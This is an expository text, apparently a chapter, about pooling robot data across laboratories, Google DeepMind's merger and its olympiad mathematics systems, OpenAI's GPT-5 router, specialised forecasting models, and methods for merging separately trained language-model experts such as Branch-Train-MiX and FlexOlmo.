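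Another of their experiments is more convincing because it kept the 55-billion-parameter design and changed only the robot data. They asked the Google Robot to perform tasks that appeared in the Bridge recordings but not in its own. RT-2, trained only on the Google Robot's data, succeeded 27.3% of the time, while RT-2-X, trained on the pooled data, succeeded 75.8% of the time. When they removed Bridge from the pool, its success rate fell to 42.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on recordings from one other type of arm.

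Pooling gave the Google Robot particular skills that another robot had practised, but it did not make the robot more adaptable in general. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X, which was trained on the pooled data, scored 61%.

This transfer depended heavily on model size. A version of RT-2-X with 5 billion parameters scored 14.5% on the borrowed skills, lower than the large model trained without pooled data. Giving it a few recent images as well as the current one raised its score to 44.4%. With the same images but no training on web data, it scored zero. The pool was therefore useful mainly to developers who already had a large model trained on other data.

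### When other robots' data does harm

Differences between separately recorded datasets can mislead a model trained on all of them. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, which pools sixty datasets. When instructed in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a Coke can instead. The two tasks came from different parts of the pool, each with distinctive scenery, and the models had apparently learned to guess the task from the scenery and ignore the instruction.

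A formula from Xing and colleagues shows how this can happen when two datasets have no camera viewpoints or tasks in common. The strength of the link between viewpoint and task in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks inside the two datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, *C* is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint alone identifies the task. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, *C* is 8 and the link falls to a third.

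They also tried this on a real arm, fine-tuning a model on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then testing it with the viewpoints swapped. The model succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding recordings of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75%. Independent laboratories could probably create the same kind of overlap by agreeing to record a few common tasks, which would require some coordination but no merger.

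The proportions of the mixture also matter. He and Xu describe ReMix, a method that changes only how much each part of Open X-Embodiment counts in training. It beat equal weighting by more than 40% and weights chosen by human experts by more than 20%.

The clearest case of negative transfer comes from *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), which compares models trained on many robots with models trained on each robot alone. With expert demonstrations, the pooled models learned as well as the single-robot models. Four-legged robots, which supplied the largest share of the data, seemed to benefit from one another's data. But when the data included many poor attempts, two humanoids, the Unitree H1 and G1, did markedly worse when trained on the pooled data than when trained alone. The poor attempts did not cause this harm when each robot was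 trained separately. A laboratory with an unusual robot may therefore have good reason to stay out of a pool that benefits most of its members.

### Newer models

Developers of recent models have mostly pooled data from several kinds of robot within one company. In *π0.5* (2025), the American company Physical Intelligence trained a model for wheeled household robots with two arms, using about 400 hours of recordings from these robots in around 100 homes, along with data from other robots. The researchers then removed parts of the training data and tested each version of the model on household tasks in mock homes that were not in that data. Performance dropped significantly without the data from stationary arms in other homes. It also dropped without the data from various laboratory robots, and dropped further without both.

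Those other robots had also seen different homes and done different tasks, so it is hard to say exactly what transferred. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) sets out three possibilities: the model may learn movements from the other robots, learn a general plan for the task, or simply benefit from seeing more varied images. Matched demonstrations, in which different robots do the same task in the same scene, can make the pooled data more useful. He and Xu report that choosing data this way improved transfer between real robots by 22.5% without new recordings.

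Google DeepMind made a more controlled comparison in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), using three robots: ALOHA, a two-armed machine with a lot of data; a pair of Franka arms with a moderate amount; and Apollo, a humanoid with very little. For each robot, it compared a model trained only on that robot's data, one trained on data from all three, and one that also used a training method called Motion Transfer. It alternated the models on the same robot so that small differences between machines would not distort the results.

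Apollo gained most from the other robots' data and the Franka arms also benefited, but ALOHA gained little until the researchers added Motion Transfer. These results agree with the 2023 finding that pooling helps most where data are scarce. Motion Transfer helped Apollo less, perhaps because a humanoid differs too much from the other two robots. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind has since announced two successors, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (July 2026) and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026).

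The most impressive transfer so far may be the shirt folding in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence. The company had recorded most of its laundry folding on light, two-armed robots and none of it on a pair of UR5e arms, which are much longer and heavier. The model still folded shirts on the UR5e arms with an 80% success rate. Ten experienced human operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, managed 80.6% by remote control. The model also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robots had often tilted the gripper. Still, Ai and colleagues put success at only 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot, compared with often above 90% for familiar ones.

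They also found a way to use poor recordings. They sorted their laundry data by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data, and on all of it. Without labels, adding the worse recordings could make the model worse. When each recording was labelled with its speed, quality and mistakes, the model kept improving as the dataset grew. The labels let the model learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them when asked for a good one.

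### Who gained and who could check the results

The 34 laboratories remained separate, with their own robots, staff and research plans, and nobody told them what to record. A shared data format was enough to produce transfer between their machines. Training was much more concentrated. A team at Google DeepMind trained both RT-1-X and RT-2-X, according to *Learning From Others*, an article on the electronics site Hackster.

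Laboratories with little data got a better model for their own robot. Google also benefited, since its robot learned new skills largely from a university's recordings. The gain for the WidowX, the robot used to make those recordings, is less clear. In WidowX tests, RT-2-X beat an RT-1 model trained on a single dataset at Stanford but only matched one at Berkeley, and RT-2-X's larger size may explain its lead at Stanford.

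O'Neill and colleagues released the dataset, sample code and RT-1-X, which is small enough to run on a laboratory's own computers. They did not list RT-2-X among the releases, and during the tests it ran on a cloud service. Other groups could therefore examine RT-1-X's 50% gain much more easily than RT-2-X's threefold one. The open data also allowed outsiders to compete. OpenVLA, an open model trained on part of the pool, later beat RT-2-X with a seventh as many parameters, as He and Xu note. The group with the largest model therefore lost its lead, though the comparison does not show which change made the difference because it involves two whole systems.

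Independent checks are still rare in the field. He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers. In 145 of them, the researchers had isolated what was supposed to transfer. Only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and none had an independent replication that met the survey's definition.

Newer work relies more on data collected under central management. Xing and colleagues write that leading models, including π0.5, largely avoid Open X-Embodiment in favour of carefully controlled datasets. This is overstated for π0.5. *π0.5* lists Open X-Embodiment among the data for the first stage of training, though the developers dropped all the laboratory data from the second. Still, a single manager can require the same cameras everywhere and pay people to label every mistake, while a voluntary pool is limited to what its members already have. In a comparison cited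 by He and Xu, a model trained on AgiBot World, a dataset collected to one standard, completed tasks about 30% more often than one trained on Open X-Embodiment. The test resembled the AgiBot data, however, so familiarity may explain some of the advantage.

Physical Intelligence has a public code repository for π0 and π0.5, but it offers its latest models through a hosted service, announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026). Customers upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it over the internet. A small laboratory can get a capable robot this way without paying to train a large model. It can measure how well the robot works, but measuring how much other robots' data contributed would require that data and enough computing power to retrain the model without it.

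## Google DeepMind and OpenAI merge their teams and models

In April 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, merged its two AI laboratories into Google DeepMind so that they would build one general-purpose model together. The laboratories were Google Brain, based mainly in California, and DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. About six months later, Google DeepMind trained the pooled robot models RT-1-X and RT-2-X. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to combine models rather than teams by putting its chat and reasoning lines under a single name, GPT-5. Between the merger and GPT-5, both companies' results in olympiad mathematics allowed a fairly clear comparison of specialised and general systems.

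### Why Google merged its laboratories

Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced the merger to employees in a message titled *Google DeepMind*, which gave speed as the main reason. Pichai, who runs Alphabet, expected a single team backed by Google's computing resources to make much faster progress. Hassabis, who had led DeepMind, took charge of the new unit. Jeff Dean, a founder of Google Brain, became Google's chief scientist.

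Dean gave more detail in a later interview with three colleagues, which The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. He had been helping to direct work on the language models PaLM and PaLM 2 while Oriol Vinyals led similar work at DeepMind. In a half-page memo, Dean argued that it was silly to split the company's best ideas and its computing power between teams that weren't really collaborating. Noam Shazeer, another leader of the project, said one unified team was much better than five small ones.

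Hassabis also stressed computing power, saying that even Google did not have enough of it for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). This is the minimum-budget argument for pooling, made by someone who knew Google's budget. But much smaller companies, such as Anthropic, were training competitive models in the same years, so he presumably meant two projects at the scale Google wanted.

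The merger changed who divided up the chips and the staff, but not who owned the laboratories. Google Research, which had housed the Brain team, stayed separate. A year later, Google moved the model-building teams still in Google Research into Google DeepMind so that all the compute-intensive work would happen in one place, as Pichai explained in *Building for our AI future*. Google Research kept algorithms, quantum computing and applied science, so a good deal of exploratory work remained outside Google DeepMind.

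Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, similarly said in the interview that exploration had mattered more than how teams were organised ten years earlier, but that building a large model had since become a major operation that needed focus. By 2023 both laboratories were training large language models of the same basic design at great expense. This weakened Nelson's case for parallel projects, because a second in-house attempt cost more than it once had and was less likely to reveal anything new.

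### What followed the merger

The merged unit's first project was Gemini, whose name means "twins" in Latin and refers to the two teams. Google says it released Gemini 1.0 in three sizes in December 2023, about eight months after the merger, and Gemini 1.5 Pro a few months later. Pichai credits the merger with speeding up the work. Lichtenberg writes that Alphabet's shares rose about 65% by the end of 2025, helped by Gemini 3 and a popular image generator.

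It is hard to tell how much of this came from merging. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Facing that pressure, Google would probably have moved more chips and engineers to language models under any management structure. Gemini's developers could also draw on years of published research from inside and outside Google. Vinyals dates the start of the project to early 2023, so some of the joint work may have begun before the merger was official.

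The laboratories also produced major advances while they were separate. Researchers at Google, several of them in the Brain team, invented the Transformer in 2017. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Hassabis told *Fortune* that about 90% of the modern AI industry rests on technology or discoveries from the two groups. He is not a neutral judge, but even half that figure would be good evidence for letting separate groups explore. That record is weaker evidence against the merger, because testing the original Transformer took far less computing power than testing a frontier model does now.

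In August 2026 much of the team that had argued for unity broke up. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was by then months behind its June launch target. Hassabis became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu, the only one of the four people in the interview who remained, took over daily operations. Dean and Vinyals left to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. Shazeer had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic.

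In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the changes as a way to move faster. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with cloud computing, so it is again helping to fund a separate group of AI researchers, though it does not manage this one. The delay shows a disadvantage of having one flagship project, since no second in-house team had a rival model ready when the first was late. It does not show that the merger was a mistake, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

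### Two specialised systems at the 2024 olympiad

After its laboratories merged, Google DeepMind still used separate specialised systems for some tasks. In 2024 it tackled the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, using AlphaProof for algebra and number theory and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours.

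AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. For example, a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and derive 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step does not. This check catches plausible but false steps, which can go unnoticed when a language model writes a proof in English.

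The drawback is that people have written very little mathematics in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof got round the shortage:

1. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof's own language model searched through possible proof steps for a proof or a disproof of each one.
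3. Lean checked what it found.
4. Training on the successful proofs made the model better at finding harder ones.

The last three steps use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its attempts earn. The algorithm came from AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. A faulty translation did little harm in training, because the system could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. In the contest, an error would have meant solving the wrong problem, so people translated the six olympiad problems by hand.

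AlphaGeometry 2 has two parts that take turns. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules to a diagram until it can deduce nothing more. If it has not reached the goal, a language model based on Gemini adds a point or line, and the engine runs again. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the 2024 problem in 19 seconds. The language model added a point E that made a right angle with two existing points. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which the engine used to complete the proof.

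The engine also made the training data. It deduced facts from random diagrams, then worked backwards to find which points and steps each fact depended on (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). This produced around 300 million theorems without using any human-written problems.

Much of the improvement on the first AlphaGeometry came from better communication between the parts. In the original, the engine received suggestions from the language model but passed almost nothing back. In the new version, the language model is given the facts the engine has already deduced, further facts that would follow if the goal were true, and others that look true in the diagram. The system also runs several searches at once, and each adds the facts it proves to a shared database for the others to use. This database is much like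 Hearsay-II's blackboard, except that it holds only proved facts.

AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone solved 16 of 50 problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, and the full system solved 42. Two general reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Gemini, solved none. Six of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry 2 did not solve involved inequalities or a variable number of points, which its geometric language could not express, so a more powerful engine would not have helped with them.

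At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days on some problems.

### General models at the 2025 olympiad

A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35. Google's entry was a version of Gemini that explores several possible solutions in parallel before it answers (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). When Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's result in July 2025, he said it came from an experimental general-purpose reasoning model.

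| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | Formal languages, translated by people | Official wording | Official wording |
| Time | 19 seconds to three days a problem | Within the contest limit | Within the contest limit |
| Graders | Two mathematicians | Olympiad coordinators | Three former medallists |

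The scores differ by only one problem, and the later score came on a different exam paper after another year of research, so the difference is weak evidence about which approach is better. In 2025, a system made of specialised parts also solved five of the six problems. Harmonic's Aristotle combines a search for Lean proofs with an informal reasoner and a geometry solver (Achim et al., *Aristotle*, 2025).

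The general models read the problems in the same form as the students did, so nobody had to translate them, and they finished in hours rather than days. One model could attempt every kind of problem, including kinds for which nobody had designed a formal language. But Google and OpenAI gave up automatic checking, so people had to read the proofs to check whether they were right.

### What the general models inherited

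Google's general model drew substantially on specialised work. Luong and Lockhart write that the team gave it extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and problem-solving data, a curated collection of good solutions, and some hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Seven of the eight people Google DeepMind had credited with leading or contributing to AlphaGeometry 2 also appear among the main contributors to the 2025 entry.

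The earlier geometry research also gave some evidence that ordinary language might be enough. Chervonyi and colleagues found that a model trained on geometry in ordinary language did about as well as one trained in their special notation. Models trained in different ways had slightly different skills, and a search that combined them solved more problems than any one model alone.

The specialised systems also relied on Gemini, which had translated AlphaProof's training problems and formed the basis of AlphaGeometry 2's language model. During the 2024 contest, the company was also testing a system that reasoned in natural language and did not need problems translated into a formal language. It was therefore pursuing at least three approaches to mathematics at once, a variety that people usually expect from separate firms.

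It is harder to say whether the specialised systems were necessary. OpenAI reached the same score without access to AlphaProof, whose method Google DeepMind did not publish in full until November 2025. But in 2022 OpenAI had published its own research on proving olympiad problems in Lean, and Wei stressed reinforcement learning when describing the 2025 model. The safest conclusion is that rewarding a model for correct reasoning was important to both companies, and that mathematics was a convenient place to develop the technique because answers can often be checked.

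### From the olympiad to open problems

Since then, general models have done more of the theorem proving, while the proof checker has stayed a separate program. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro draft incomplete Lean proofs and can call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. The system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a more basic loop, a general model writes a proof, Lean checks it and the model revises it. According to *Eureka* (2026), this loop solved the same nine problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

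*Eureka* takes the simple approach further. Its developers connected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with freely available weights, to a pool of Lean checkers without any special training for the task. The system proved 670 of 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an American university competition, and completed 850 of 866 tasks that required proving programs correct. Lean took only 9% of the running time. A university group can now run a theorem prover of this quality without a specialised model or a large laboratory's permission, though someone must still have paid to train the general model.

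Early successes on open problems were sometimes less impressive than they looked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one Erdős problem solved in January 2026 had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test, and that others were solved with known methods. This criticism does not apply to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October.

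The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. A formula has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false values meets every condition. Trying all assignments takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Faster methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of *n*, and the hypothesis was that no method could make that fraction shrink towards zero as *n* grows.

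*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method for solving 3-SAT in which the exponent of the running time grows more slowly than the number of variables, *n*. If the exponent were *n* divided by its base-2 logarithm (an illustration, not the paper's actual bound), it would be about a tenth of *n* for a thousand variables and a twentieth for a million, and the fraction would keep falling as *n* grew. The method also counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and Anthropic formalised the result in Lean.

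OpenAI announced its own refutation a day before Anthropic's paper appeared. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The two companies had paid for much the same discovery, but neither could have kept the result to itself for long, and mathematicians had two arguments to simplify.

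The result matters for theory rather than practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory. He also confirmed that its Lean statement expressed the intended result, for a slightly weaker bound. A person still has to check this, because Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Translation is still difficult, though less so than it was for Google's experts in 2024.

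The internal Claude model's success shows that a descendant of a general language model can reach the research frontier in a field where specialised systems produced the best results only two years earlier. It is not evidence that an ordinary chat model would have succeeded, because the internal model may have had extra mathematical training, as Deep Think did.

### OpenAI's router

By mid-2025, ChatGPT's users had to choose from a confusing list of models. Some, such as GPT-4o, answered at once, while others, such as o3, reasoned at length first and did better on hard problems but were slow and expensive. OpenAI wanted to remove the choice. *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) described a "unified system" made up of a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that decided which should answer.

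The router chose between the models based on the type of conversation, how complex the question seemed, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought, for example by writing "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on data from real use, including when people switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct. When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models took over.

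Suppose, for illustration, that a quick answer uses 1 unit of compute and a reasoned one uses 20, and that 10 questions in every 100 need reasoning. Sending all 100 to the reasoning model uses 2,000 units, while a perfect router uses only 290. A router that sends two of the ten hard questions to the quick model uses even less, 252, but two people get a poor answer and may not know that the same product could have given them a better one. The router also has to estimate how hard a question is before any model has tried to answer it, and even a short question can be very hard.

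On launch day the router failed for several hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and promised to adjust how the router chose models and to show more clearly which one was answering. Many users were also upset that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o without warning, because they liked its manner. Within days the company restored it for paying customers and added a menu for choosing between automatic, fast and thinking modes, although it had intended to remove the need to choose a model.

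The router brought reasoning models to more people. Altman said the share of users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. But *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped automatically routing free users and those on its cheapest paid plan. They now got the fast model unless they asked for a reasoning model.

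In August 2025, OpenAI said it planned to combine the abilities in a single model, but its next releases still came in separate versions. GPT-5.1 had Instant and Thinking versions in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 added a Pro version a month later. OpenAI also had a separate Codex line for programming, but that split did not last as long. *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) describes a main reasoning model that incorporates the programming ability of GPT-5.3-Codex.

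Most of the remaining divisions between models were therefore based on thinking time and cost rather than subject. Google divides its models in a similar way. Its Flash models are cheaper than its Pro models, and Vinyals said he was surprised that each new Flash matched or beat the previous Pro. Some models are specialised by subject, such as the Cyber model Pichai mentioned in August 2026. But both companies seem to have found it easier to combine subjects in one model than to make one model both quick and thorough at an acceptable price.

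### Where specialised models still lead

Weather forecasting has moved towards specialised models instead. Google DeepMind's hurricane model only predicts tropical storms, and the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

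The meteorologist Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), compared the AI model with the centre's official forecasts up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. The comparison covers only part of one season, but it is a demanding test because the official forecasters could consult the AI model as well as their other sources.

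The model does integrate two tasks that used to be separate. Forecasters traditionally relied on global simulations for a storm's path and on detailed regional ones for its strength. *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (June 2025) explains that Google DeepMind trained a single model on both a reconstruction of the world's past weather and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Positive transfer between these two kinds of weather data greatly improved its forecasts, but there is little reason to think that adding essays or computer code would have helped further.

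Hurricane forecasting suits a specialised model because the task hardly changes. The model always takes in atmospheric measurements and predicts a storm's path and strength. It has decades of records to learn from, and forecasters can check its predictions against the actual storm within days. Much of a general model's training goes into working out what a chat user wants, which the hurricane model never has to do.

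Olympiad geometry shares several of these features, yet small specialised programs do very well at it. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) tested a symbolic engine that added points to the diagram at random, without a language model. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, the same number as the first AlphaGeometry. With some hand-written rules for choosing the points, it solved 28, and it solved each of the geometry problems of 2024 and 2025 in less than 20 seconds. Anyone who only wanted to solve such problems would have little reason to pay for a frontier language model.

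But someone has to put each problem into the engine's notation first, and the engine can't help with the other five olympiad problems. General models have the advantage when requests are in ordinary language, vary widely, or mix subjects so that no one can tell in advance which specialised model to use. They can also improve suddenly. Chervonyi and colleagues reported in February 2025 that general reasoning models had solved none of their 50 geometry problems, and that July a general model solved the olympiad's geometry problem along with four others. Specialised systems' lead is probably least secure in fields that people mostly describe in words. A hurricane model's lead looks safer, because a general model would have to learn from the same atmospheric records to match it, and it would be easier for the general model to run the hurricane model as a tool.

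## Building one model from separately trained parts

Google DeepMind and OpenAI owned all the models they combined. Independent groups can also build one model together if each trains a copy of the same starting model on its own subject and someone then combines the copies. They don't need a shared computing centre, and some methods let them keep their data private from each other.

### Averaging weights

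The cheapest way to join *k* models of the same design is to average their weights, number by number:

θ = *w*<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>θ<sub>k</sub>

Here θ<sub>1</sub> is the full list of weights in the first model, *w*<sub>1</sub> is that model's share in the average, and the shares add up to 1. The merged model is the same size as each original, so it takes no more compute to run.

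Averaging weights can fail because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, and the right answer is always four times the input. Two groups start from (2, 2), and training moves their copies slightly, to (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1). Each copy multiplies its input by 3.99, and their average, (2, 2), multiplies it by exactly 4. A third group that started elsewhere might arrive at (−2, −2), which also multiplies the input by exactly 4. But averaging that model with (2, 2) gives (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input.

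Large networks have a vast number of equivalent solutions like these, and copies of one trained model tend to stay close to the same solution. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters using perplexity, which scores how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 14 is like choosing among 14 equally likely words, so lower is better. Averaging models that shared only their random initial weights gave perplexities in the thousands.

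Averaging models that began from a trained starting point worked only when the models better suited to the text got larger shares. In the largest models tested, equal shares gave a perplexity of 18.0, worse than the 14.2 of a single model trained on all the subjects together. Giving larger shares to the better-suited models lowered the perplexity to 13.4.

Even copies of the same trained model can become too different to average well. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model long extra training on different subjects and then averaged them. The averaged model scored 6.5 out of 100 across a range of tests, compared with 31.3 for the original model. When they left out the longest stage of the extra training, the averaged model scored 36.9.

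### Copying a seed model and joining the experts

Branch-Train-Merge avoids much of this trouble by leaving the specialised copies, or experts, intact:

1. One group trains a seed model on varied text.
2. Each participating group takes a copy.
3. Each trains its copy on one subject, such as law or medicine, without communicating with the others.
4. When someone uses the system, the experts predict the next word separately, and the system averages their predictions.

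The average gives more weight to experts whose subject matches the text so far. The system estimates this match from how well each expert has predicted that text. Suppose a document looks 80% likely to be legal and 20% likely to be medical. If the legal expert gives the word "court" a 50% chance of coming next and the medical expert gives it 5%, the combined chance is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%, or 41%.

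With eight subjects, the experts reached a perplexity of 13.0, against 14.2 for a single model with the same training budget. They also did better on subjects that none of them had been trained on. Specialisation seems to be the reason, because eight models trained on random portions of the same text scored 17.4. However, the eight experts together had 10.4 billion weights, against 1.3 billion in the single model, so using them all takes far more computing.

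Training an expert took at most 16 processors at once, while the single model needed 128. The method only partly suits small groups, because the seed model also needed 128 processors and used half of the total training budget. The researchers still saw gains when they cut the seed's share to 10%, but the best results came at around 40–60%.

*Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) applies the same method to languages. Training on language families before individual languages improved the results further.

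Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta combined separately trained expert models into one in *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024). They started with the company's Llama 2, which has 7 billion weights, and trained one copy each on mathematics, computer code and Wikipedia. Each layer has an attention part, which relates every token to the others, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token by itself. They averaged the copies' attention parts but kept all three feed-forward parts, along with Llama 2's original one, as four experts in a mixture of experts.

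A router in each layer chooses two of the four for every token. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, the router multiplies it by a table of learned weights, *W*, to get one score per expert. It keeps the two highest scores and turns them into shares with a function called softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total. The output of the layer is then

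*y* = *g*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *g*<sub>2</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + *g*<sub>3</sub>*F*<sub>3</sub>(*x*) + *g*<sub>4</sub>*F*<sub>4</sub>(*x*)

where *F*<sub>1</sub> is the first expert and *g*<sub>1</sub> its share. Say the scores are 2 for mathematics, 1 for code, 0 for Wikipedia and −1 for the original. Mathematics gets a share of 0.73 and code gets 0.27. The other two get zero, so the computer can skip them. The router in GPT-5, by contrast, picked a whole model to answer each question.

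The routers need training and the averaged attention parts need repair, so the team finished by training the merged model on the combined text from all the parts, using 80 billion tokens and 23% of the computing budget. The merged model averaged 47.9 across the tests, compared with 40.7 for Llama 2 and 43.4 for Branch-Train-Merge. But a mixture of experts trained jointly from the beginning, with slightly more computing, averaged 47.3. Separate training was therefore about as good as joint training here, and its main advantage was that it processed more than twice as much text with a similar amount of computing.

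Training an expert on one subject also had uneven effects on others. Training on mathematics almost doubled the score on one programming test, from 12.8 to 25.0. Training on code slightly lowered the score on school mathematics problems, from 14.7 to 12.0, and halved the score on a trivia test. The merged model recovered the lost general knowledge because it still had the other experts.

When the experts are joined, the router can also overuse a few of them and rarely use the rest. Without a correction, this router relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. The team added a penalty for uneven use, which in a shortened version of the final stage raised the programming score from 19.5 to 27.4 but lowered the mathematics score from 34.6 to 29.8. Whoever runs the final stage can therefore use this one setting to give some contributors' experts more weight than others.

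### FlexOlmo and data that owners won't share

A hospital or a newspaper would have to hand over its text to take part in that final stage. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that skips the stage. Most of the team worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models.

The process starts with a public model with 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner downloads it and builds a small mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains only the other expert on private text. Because every owner's expert is trained alongside the same frozen one, the experts are likely to work together when combined.

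The router is also built from separate parts, with each owner supplying an expert and its row in the table *W*. The owner starts the row as an average of numerical summaries of their documents, then trains it together with the expert. To assemble the full model, someone only has to stack the rows and add the experts.

Each private expert is trained alongside only the public expert, never another owner's, so the router may send it tokens that another owner's expert would handle better. The team therefore subtracts a small amount from each private expert's score. If the mathematics expert scores 3.0 and the public expert 2.8, a deduction of 0.5 puts the public expert ahead. Owners can also pick out public documents that resemble their private ones, and whoever assembles the model can use these to tune the router.

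The team compared the method with earlier ones using four experts, for public text, mathematics, educational text and code:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, final stage on public text only | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without the frozen partner in training | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
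| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the computing, all the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo beat the best earlier merging method by about 10%, and did so again with eight experts, scoring 52.4 to 47.6. Shi and colleagues also report a 41% average gain over the public model, but their published averages show gains of only about 30% with four experts and 24% with eight. About two-thirds of the four-expert gain came from mathematics and programming, where the public model had scored 8.1 and 1.0. A data owner whose subject the public model already handles well should expect a much smaller gain.

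The frozen partner accounts for most of FlexOlmo's advantage, since the score fell by about eight points without it. The comparison with joint training is less clear, because FlexOlmo did slightly better with the same amount of computing, but joint training on all the data did clearly better with twice as much. A group that can legally pool its data and has enough computing power would probably still prefer to train jointly.

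Combining the experts gave some benefit beyond what each could do alone. On a set of nine multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.4 and each private expert scored lower, but the combination scored 71.0.

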